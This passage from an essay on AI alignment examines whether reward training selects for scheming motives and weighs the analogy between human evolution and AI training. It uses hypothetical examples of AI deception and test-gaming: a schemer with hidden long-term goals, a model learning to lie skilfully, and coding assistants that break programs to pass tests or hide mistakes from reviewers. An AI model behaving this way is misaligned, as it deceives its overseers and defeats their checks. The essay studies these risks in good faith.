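A population can also be imaginary. Many informal arguments treat training as equivalent to taking every possible setting of a network's parameters, discarding those that score badly and picking one of the rest at random. This resembles Sober's classroom if the candidates for admission were every possible child. If this picture is accurate, we can predict a network's values by finding which values are most common among high-scoring networks.

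Two studies tested a version of this picture for supervised learning. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues used guess and check, which involves no gradients. The program sets all of a network's weights at random and repeats this until the network fits the training examples. *Neural Redshift* (2024), a study of networks with random weights, reports that the networks that fit the training examples also did well on new ones. This suggests that gradient descent is not needed to explain why trained networks generalise.

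The number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the number of examples. If random networks answered yes-or-no questions like coin tosses, fitting ten examples would take about a thousand guesses and fitting thirty would take about a billion. Real networks don't behave like coin tosses, but guess and check would still take far too many guesses to produce anything like a language model.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues made a more detailed comparison. Let f be a function, meaning a complete set of answers to the possible questions, and let P(f) be the chance that a network with random parameters computes it. Many different parameter settings can compute the same function. If we keep only the networks that fit a training set S, the chance of getting f is

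P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it doesn't

where P(S) is the chance that a random network fits S at all. Mingard and colleagues estimated these probabilities for a series of standard networks and datasets. They also trained networks many times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) until they made no errors on S, and estimated how often training arrived at each function.

The two sets of probabilities correlated closely. Under both methods, a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the results, and these tended to be simple and to generalise well. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like a random draw from the networks that fit the training data, and that it is not the main source of the networks' bias towards simple functions. They also describe smaller effects that depend on the choice of optimiser.

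Under this formula, fitting the training data rules out some functions but leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Suppose 1,000 functions fit. One is simple, and random parameters produce it once in 10,000 draws. The other 999 are complicated, and each turns up once in a billion draws. The simple function then has a 99% chance of being the result.

The odds that a random draw would produce a schemer depend on how much of the parameter space produces each motive, not just on how many motives there are. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there may be a million scheming motives that would earn high scores and only one motive the trainers intended. But Mingard's results suggest that such shares of the space can be extremely unequal, so scheming wouldn't necessarily be a million times more likely. Nobody has measured the shares for motives, so we can't yet say whether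 a random draw would favour scheming or the intended motive.

*Neural Redshift* argues that Chiang and colleagues' title is misleading, because what matters is how the weights determine the function. Their result held under a different measure of error, but it disappeared with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. With ordinary architectures, random weights nearly always produce simple functions, and those generalise if they fit the data. Some networks fit the data but generalise badly, though random weights seldom produce them. On this account, the architecture explains much of why one function that fits the data turns up rather than another.

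The debate has continued in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), which examines the question theoretically, and in *Deep lifts* (2026), which claims in its subtitle that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

### Why the path matters

A random draw is a poor model of training by reward. Unlike these experiments, such training usually starts from a pretrained network, not from random weights, and may not move far from it. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, GRPO moved the model far less than an evolution strategy that reached similar accuracy. The result then depends on which high-scoring networks lie close to the starting point. Networks further away may be far more numerous without affecting the result.

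Training may be unable to reach even nearby solutions. Suppose a network has one parameter, ranging from −10 to 10, and receives the maximum reward when the parameter is between 1 and 2 or between −9 and −5. A random draw from the successful values lands in the wider region 80% of the time. But if training starts at 0, where the reward rises to the right and falls to the left, small steps up the gradient will always end in the narrower region.

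Gradient training also depends on how well the unfinished versions of a solution score. A skilful lie might score as well as an honest answer, but a model usually has to lie clumsily before it can lie well. If the graders catch and penalise clumsy lies, training may never reach the skilful ones. The order of training could then matter a lot, since the same penalties might come too late for a model that is already good at lying. This application is speculative and assumes that honesty learned early survives as the model becomes more capable.

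A network trained by reward produces its own training examples, whereas in supervised learning the examples are usually the same whatever the network does. Chance early in training can therefore change which behaviour is rewarded more later. Suppose a coding assistant can look for bugs by reading error logs or by adding print statements. Each method works 30% of the time at first and improves by half a percentage point with every use. If the assistant happens to read logs in 60 of its first 100 attempts and add print statements in the other 40, reading logs will then work 60% of the time and print statements 50%, so reward will favour reading logs. If the split had been reversed, reward would have favoured print statements, even though the trainers' scoring rule and what each method could eventually achieve would be the same.

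Mingard's results are consistent with this, since the path training takes can matter in principle and still make little difference in a particular kind of training. But the results concern networks that start from random weights and learn a fixed set of answers without error, so we can't use them to estimate how often reward training would give a language model one motive rather than another.

### Which explanations of a learned value survive

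Suppose a trained assistant values passing tests, and will break a working program to pass them. Someone who asks why may be asking why it values passing tests rather than writing working programs, why that value persisted, or how it arose.

Reward can explain why a network acquired one preference rather than another if the two earned different amounts. Suppose passing faulty tests scored higher than writing working programs, and the same starting network would have come to prefer working programs under a better grader. Then the difference in reward explains the network's preference for passing the tests. Sober's argument doesn't apply here, because it concerns individuals that selection leaves unchanged. If both preferences earned the same throughout training, reward explains neither, and the explanation has to come from the starting network, its architecture, the order of its experiences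 or luck.

Explaining why a value persists requires different evidence. During training, a value may last because reward keeps strengthening it, or merely because no later update weakens it. If the parameters are fixed after training, that is enough to explain why the value lasts. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field's habit of treating learning as a search that ends when the learner finds a solution, and recommends treating it as continual adaptation. If a system kept learning after release, a value would have to survive new updates, and its persistence would need a new explanation.

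Reward alone is least able to explain how the value arose. Pretraining may have supplied an interest in tests, and updates in other situations may have changed that interest before it affected any score. Reward still contributes in the way Neander describes, by making the early steps common enough for later ones to build on. A full explanation would trace those steps through successive versions of the network, which requires more than a list of the attempts that scored well.

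Researchers can check some of these explanations by repeating the training, which biologists can rarely do with evolution. They could train ten copies of the same starting network, keeping the rewards the same and varying only the random choices. If all ten came to value passing tests, an accident in one run would be an unlikely explanation. Training a second set of ten with a corrected grader would then show whether the network acquires that value even without the faulty rewards.

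## Human evolution as evidence about trained goals

Many people who worry about the goals of future AI systems treat human evolution as a kind of finished training run, because it produced minds that make plans and we know roughly what those minds want. But human evolution happened only once, whereas engineers can train the same network again with a different reward.

The argument from human evolution concerns inclusive fitness, which is an organism's genetic success through its own offspring and its effects on relatives. Suppose a woman raises two children and helps her sister raise two more than the sister could have raised alone. On average, a niece or nephew shares half as many of the woman's genes as a child does, so her inclusive fitness is roughly that of someone with three children.

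The writer Kaj Sotala sets out the argument, in order to criticise it, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. It has three steps:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. For example, they use contraception to avoid having children.
3. So even if people optimise an AI for some goal, they should not expect it to pursue that goal.

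The best-known defenders of the analogy with human evolution are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky used it in *AGI Ruin* (2022) to argue that training an AI on an exact objective need not give the AI that objective. In a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between the AI writers Jacob Cannell and TekhneMakre (a pseudonym), Soares argued that apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans later became able to reason about it, but they didn't start eating or having sex to increase their fitness. Soares expects that when an AI's abilities suddenly improve, its good behaviour will similarly fail to keep up.

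Yudkowsky and Soares develop the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the comparison as a warning to anyone who thinks that continually selecting friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of people's taste for sweet and fatty foods, which led them to eat healthily until they invented fast food. Once technology improved, a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became large.

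Sotala distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from this history. The weaker is that an AI's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, and the stronger is that it will shift catastrophically unless something prevents it. The objections to the argument count much more against the stronger conclusion.

### Sotala's moths

Sotala objects to the first premise with an example of selective breeding. A breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 of them. Their colour depends on one gene, which has a light version and a dark version. Each moth carries two copies, so there are 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, and the light version's share is 0.60. The breeder uses every light moth, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene:

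| Colour | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The light version's share rises to 5,400/8,000 = 0.675. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and fitness measures how strong that selection was. The arithmetic would be the same if birds, rather than a breeder, selected the moths.

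If the breeder preferred dark moths to the same degree, the dark version's fitness would be 42.5 and the light version's 30. Whichever version the breeder favours ends up with the higher fitness, so we can't tell from "selected for fitness" which trait the breeder favoured. Reward is similar in that it sets the strength of an update.

Sotala adds that natural selection keeps changing what it favours. When a few bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, they kill their competitors and spread. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that have stopped. On this view, we should ask whether people still have the particular traits that selection favoured, such as wanting sex and caring for children, and most do. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so 78% had children or wanted them.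 He concludes that if training consistently favours one thing, an AI may keep pursuing it even more reliably than people pursue what selection favoured in them.

Sotala is right that fitness is not a trait like colour. But he compares the traits that evolution favours with the fixed criterion used in AI training, such as classifying pictures correctly. The traits that training favours can change too. A commenter on his essay points out that a program learning Go against copies of itself may win with a tactic only until the copies learn to counter it. Evolution's criterion is also fairly constant, because the bacteria that made the toxin and those that later stopped making it both spread by leaving more descendants. Sotala replies that the Go program's rewards always push it towards winning positions. That is a real difference, but it has more to do with what the learner can detect. A network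 can detect a winning position on the board, but early humans could not see or taste inclusive fitness.

### Old drives in new conditions

The same commenter argues that the case for worry requires only that evolution produced drives that leave the choice of behaviour to reasoning, not that it had a single objective. The drive to breathe specifies almost exactly what to do, but curiosity and the fear of death do not. For most of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same fear, curiosity and concern for others as their ancestors built laboratories and international organisations and eradicated smallpox, although selection had never acted on those behaviours.

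This allows a version of the argument that avoids Sotala's objection. Selection favoured certain drives because of their effects in ancestral conditions, but the same drives can have quite different effects in new conditions. Training could likewise give an AI drives that produce rewarded behaviour during training and different behaviour later.

Sotala accepts that old drives can produce new behaviour, but doubts that this is alarming. People thousands of years ago would have understood a story about a magic that ends disease, even without following the technical details. He suggests that if an AI extended its drives in such a recognisable way, we would generally be happy with the result.

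That depends on which drives it has. A coding assistant may have learned to produce reports that satisfy its reviewers. While it is weak, the easiest way to do this is to write good code. If it later becomes able to deceive the reviewers, the same drive may lead it to hide its mistakes. Its trainers would not want this result, even though the motive behind it would be recognisable.

Sperm donation is a clearer example from the comments. A few donors have hundreds of offspring. A man with two children who had 200 more this way would multiply his number of offspring by about 100 with little effort, but very few men try. Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks in ancestral conditions, so selection could not have favoured donating to one. This explains the behaviour, but it doesn't support the idea that people value inclusive fitness. Someone who valued it for its own sake could work out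 that donating would increase it, without needing an inherited urge to donate.

In *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to promote your genes as effectively as possible. Someone whose only ultimate value was inclusive fitness should accept, but most people would presumably refuse. These examples support the second premise if it means that people don't value inclusive fitness as such. They don't show that people have stopped wanting the things that used to promote it.

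### Counting genes, people or the species

Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human evolution is an example of successful alignment, meaning a match between what an optimising process favours and what its product brings about. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species.

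TekhneMakre objected in the comments that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the population, not necessarily their total number. Suppose members of a population leave 1.05 offspring each, and gene A appears. Carriers always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, so A spreads to the whole population. But A also harms everyone, and the harm grows with its share, reaching 0.3 fewer offspring per member when everyone carries it. Each member then leaves 1.05 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.85 offspring, and a population that was growing by 5% a generation shrinks by 15%. A then has the largest possible share of the population, even though its number of copies is declining toward extinction.

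The verdict on humans also depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | How humans have done |
|---|---|
| A version of a gene, by its share of the population | Some versions gain and others lose. The shares always add up to 100%, so this gives no verdict on humans as a whole |
| A person, by inclusive fitness | Most people could have many more offspring than they do |
| The human lineage, by the match between what selection favoured and what people aim at | The lineage has survived, but its members seldom aim at inclusive fitness |
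| The species, by its numbers | An enormous success so far |

In their dialogue, Cannell prefers the species as the unit of comparison. He points out that many individuals in most species never reproduce, so individual failures are normal and even necessary for selection. TekhneMakre replies that what matters is whether an individual would have reproduced more by trying to. An animal that dies young may have wanted offspring as much as any other, but a healthy man's choice not to donate to sperm banks is evidence about his goals. TekhneMakre also argues that the lineage is a better unit of comparison than the species, because selection within our ancestors' populations did far more to shape humans than competition between species.

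The individual or the lineage seems more relevant than the species to a question about one AI's goals. Cannell partly concedes this, saying that his comparison would break down if a single AI suddenly took over the world, because the comparison relies on large populations in which individual differences average out. Even millions of copies of one model might not average out. If 1,000 unrelated people each have a 10% chance of some dangerous motive, about 100 of them will have it, but 1,000 copies of one model will either all have it or all lack it if they share whatever motives training gave the model.

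### What human numbers show

Cannell's more formal argument doesn't depend on knowing what people want. Much of the change in the world over the last 10,000 years or so has come from human brains pursuing their own goals. If those goals had conflicted badly with genetic success, the resulting world should score badly by that standard. It scores extremely well, so he concludes that the conflict can't have mattered much.

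The conclusion doesn't follow, because power can increase a population whatever its members want. TekhneMakre points out that people develop farming and medicine for many reasons, and more of them survive as a result. To find out what people want, we have to look at what they do when they no longer need to serve other ends first. Cannell calls predictions of a future population collapse circular because they assume the failure they are supposed to prove. But people's present choices about contraception and sperm donation are evidence about their goals even if the population never falls.

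One of Cannell's commenters notes that cattle exceed humans in total body mass, but only because people breed them for food. Their success is very little evidence of what cows want. As with the average survival of the sickle-cell gene, we can count descendants accurately without knowing what caused the result.

Cannell also sets a low standard for success. In *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, he defines success as avoiding extinction or near-extinction, and counts a future with only a few million humans as a partial success. By this standard, AI alignment could be called partly successful even if more than 99% of humanity were lost. Still, humans have not gone extinct, which is enough to rebut the claim that a mismatch between selection and goals must quickly lead to extinction.

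Cannell adds that if intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we should find the ruins of others that did. The lack of ruins would be good evidence against this if many species had reached human abilities, but as far as anyone knows, only one has. He also acknowledges that we could not observe a history in which our own ancestors had failed.

Another argument that humans are aligned with reproduction is that selection is still correcting their goals. A commenter puts the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that would keep the population stable. Groups that want more children replace groups that have few. This may eventually make people keener to reproduce, but it takes generations, and technology changes much faster. An AI's goals would be corrected this way only if selection for the right goals continued after its release.

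### One history and many objectives

Choosing a unit still leaves open what evolution favoured. Human evolution so far is what we would expect whether the process favoured copies of DNA molecules, inherited information in any form, or anything that lasts and multiplies. As with Fodor's frogs, these possibilities differ only in cases that have not arisen. If people one day moved their minds into computers and left no DNA behind, they would score zero by the first standard but might score highly by the others.

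Biology rules out some candidates for what selection favours. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay responding to the book among others, points out that animals don't fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, although extra copies would take very few resources. Human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. So selection doesn't simply favour having more DNA molecules. The essay argues that it favours the spread of inherited traits, and that most people do want there to be future people who resemble them.

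This weakens the claim that people are indifferent to everything selection favoured. But it also shows how easily our judgment of people's alignment changes with how we describe the objective. People look badly aligned with making as many copies of their genes as possible, but fairly well aligned with the survival of creatures like themselves. Human evolution doesn't establish which description to use when predicting an AI's goals.

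By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution's goals, because evolution does not plan and has no goals. TekhneMakre instead called a planner "selection-misaligned" if it pursues something different from what the selection process favoured. An AI that acts against the goals of the people who made it would be "values-misaligned". Trainers, unlike evolution, have goals, so an AI could be selection-misaligned and still do what its trainers want. For example, if the grader rewards passing a few tests but the assistant comes to care about writing programs that work, the assistant is selection-misaligned, but its trainers may be happy with it.

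### A genome that builds a learner

Evolution and AI training also act on different things. Evolution changes a genome, which builds a brain with its own system of reward, and the brain then learns from experience. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated both evolution and this kind of learning. Each of their creatures had one network for choosing actions and another for judging whether situations were good or bad. Genes fixed the judging network and set the starting point for the acting network, which then learned from the judgements. A creature whose genes made it judge predators as good could therefore learn to approach them.

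Training by reward has no step like this between the selection process and the mind. The update rule directly changes the network's parameters, which contain whatever knowledge and goals the network has. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes therefore maps the two cases differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In his mapping, evolution corresponds to the engineers, a genome to the code they write, a person's learning to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the behaviour of the trained network.

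Byrnes rejects only a version of the comparison with evolution that has three features: an outer process searches for an inner algorithm, the outer process does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help. He thinks that people will instead write a general learning algorithm, which will have to keep learning while it works. A defender of the comparison can answer that current language models have all three features to some degree. Gradient descent finds the parameters, nobody fully understands the result, and the model then answers questions with its parameters fixed. Byrnes discusses GPT-3, an early model of this kind, but doubts that the learning inside such a network is enough for general intelligence. His objection is therefore partly a forecast about future AI, and it is weaker if AI continues to develop from systems like these.

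Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a different objection, comparing ancient and modern people to two separate training runs, each starting with a fresh learner in a different environment. People alive today never lived in ancestral conditions, and a child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it by eating it. The usual comparison instead treats ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment, when a trained system meets new conditions. But a difference between the results of two runs is not an example of one trained system changing its behaviour after deployment.

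This is correct about what people learn, but the reward system they learn from is much older. Selection shaped the taste for sugar when sweet foods were mostly fruit and honey, and the same taste now responds to soft drinks. The inherited reward system now operates in new conditions, even though the individual learner does not. Some AI training has a similar weakness. Developers often train one network to predict which answers people will like, then use its predictions to reward another. If the second network produces answers unlike any the first was trained on, the predictions may be wrong, and training will reinforce the errors. Here, though, developers can compare the predictions with people's judgements and correct the first network within days.

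Pope also disputes Soares's claim about timing. A brain that makes two learning updates a second for 20 years makes more than a billion in one generation of evolution. Nearly everything it learned used to be lost at death. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change, on Pope's rough estimate. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so much faster than evolution. To repeat that jump, developers would have to create an inner learner with no reference to human goals, give it billions of times more computation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. This is a good reason not to infer a sudden leap in AI from human history, though Pope allows that AI systems doing AI research could cause one in another way.

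Two further differences between evolution and training make it less surprising that evolution didn't produce people who seek inclusive fitness. Before people had the concept of inclusive fitness, nobody could value it more than anyone else did, so selection had no variation to act on. Language models have already read about human values before reward training begins. Feedback on inclusive fitness also takes decades, because it depends on how many children and grandchildren survive. A creature that tried to calculate its effect on distant descendants might do worse than one that ate when hungry. A coding assistant, however, gets its score soon after it finishes a program.

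*The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly concludes that it may be impossible for genes to specify a brain that reliably grows up to want something so abstract, whatever environment it grows up in. If so, evolution's failure is weak evidence about whether training can instil a goal by adjusting the network itself. It would be stronger evidence about trying to control an AI's goals only through its architecture and training settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

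### How much evidence one case gives

Suppose we treat every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely for how often selecting a mind by some criterion produces a mind that pursues something else. The chance that it will happen with the next such mind is then 50%. Counting humans as one case where it did happen raises the chance to 67%, or only to 54% if there is a one in four chance that AI training is similar enough to evolution for the case to count. With that same one in four chance, counting humans as a success, as Cannell does, lowers the chance to 46%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little one case can move an estimate when its relevance is doubtful and people disagree about its outcome.

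Human evolution still shows that a selection process can produce a capable planner that doesn't value what the process favoured. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much. One of its commenters adds that the worry about AI doesn't depend on evolution at all, because we can't tell from a high score how a network achieved it. On this view, human evolution is one illustration of a general problem, so its mechanism need not match that of AI training in detail. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that trained goals can go wrong, but it gives no estimate of how often or how badly they will.

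Selective breeding might be a better comparison than natural selection, as *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposed after the book appeared. Breeders can change what they select when they dislike the results, as Muir did with laying hens. But breeding, like natural selection, has two levels, because breeders select genomes and the resulting animals then learn. Breeders also start with an animal whose basic drives they know, while the developers of a new AI may not know what drives it has.

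Pope thinks learning within a human life is more informative than evolution, because it changes a brain's connections in response to reward, much as training changes a network's parameters. It also provides billions of cases instead of one, and researchers can observe them directly. But all of these cases are human and begin with similar reward systems.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that any such comparison matters less now that researchers can study trained AI systems directly. Similarly, when there are reports from a particular war, people should use them to estimate its casualties, rather than the fact that most wars have killed or injured fewer than a million people. The experiments with the mouse in the maze and with o3 provide this kind of direct evidence. They are limited, and the systems they studied may be much less capable than later ones, but researchers can repeat them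 with different rewards.
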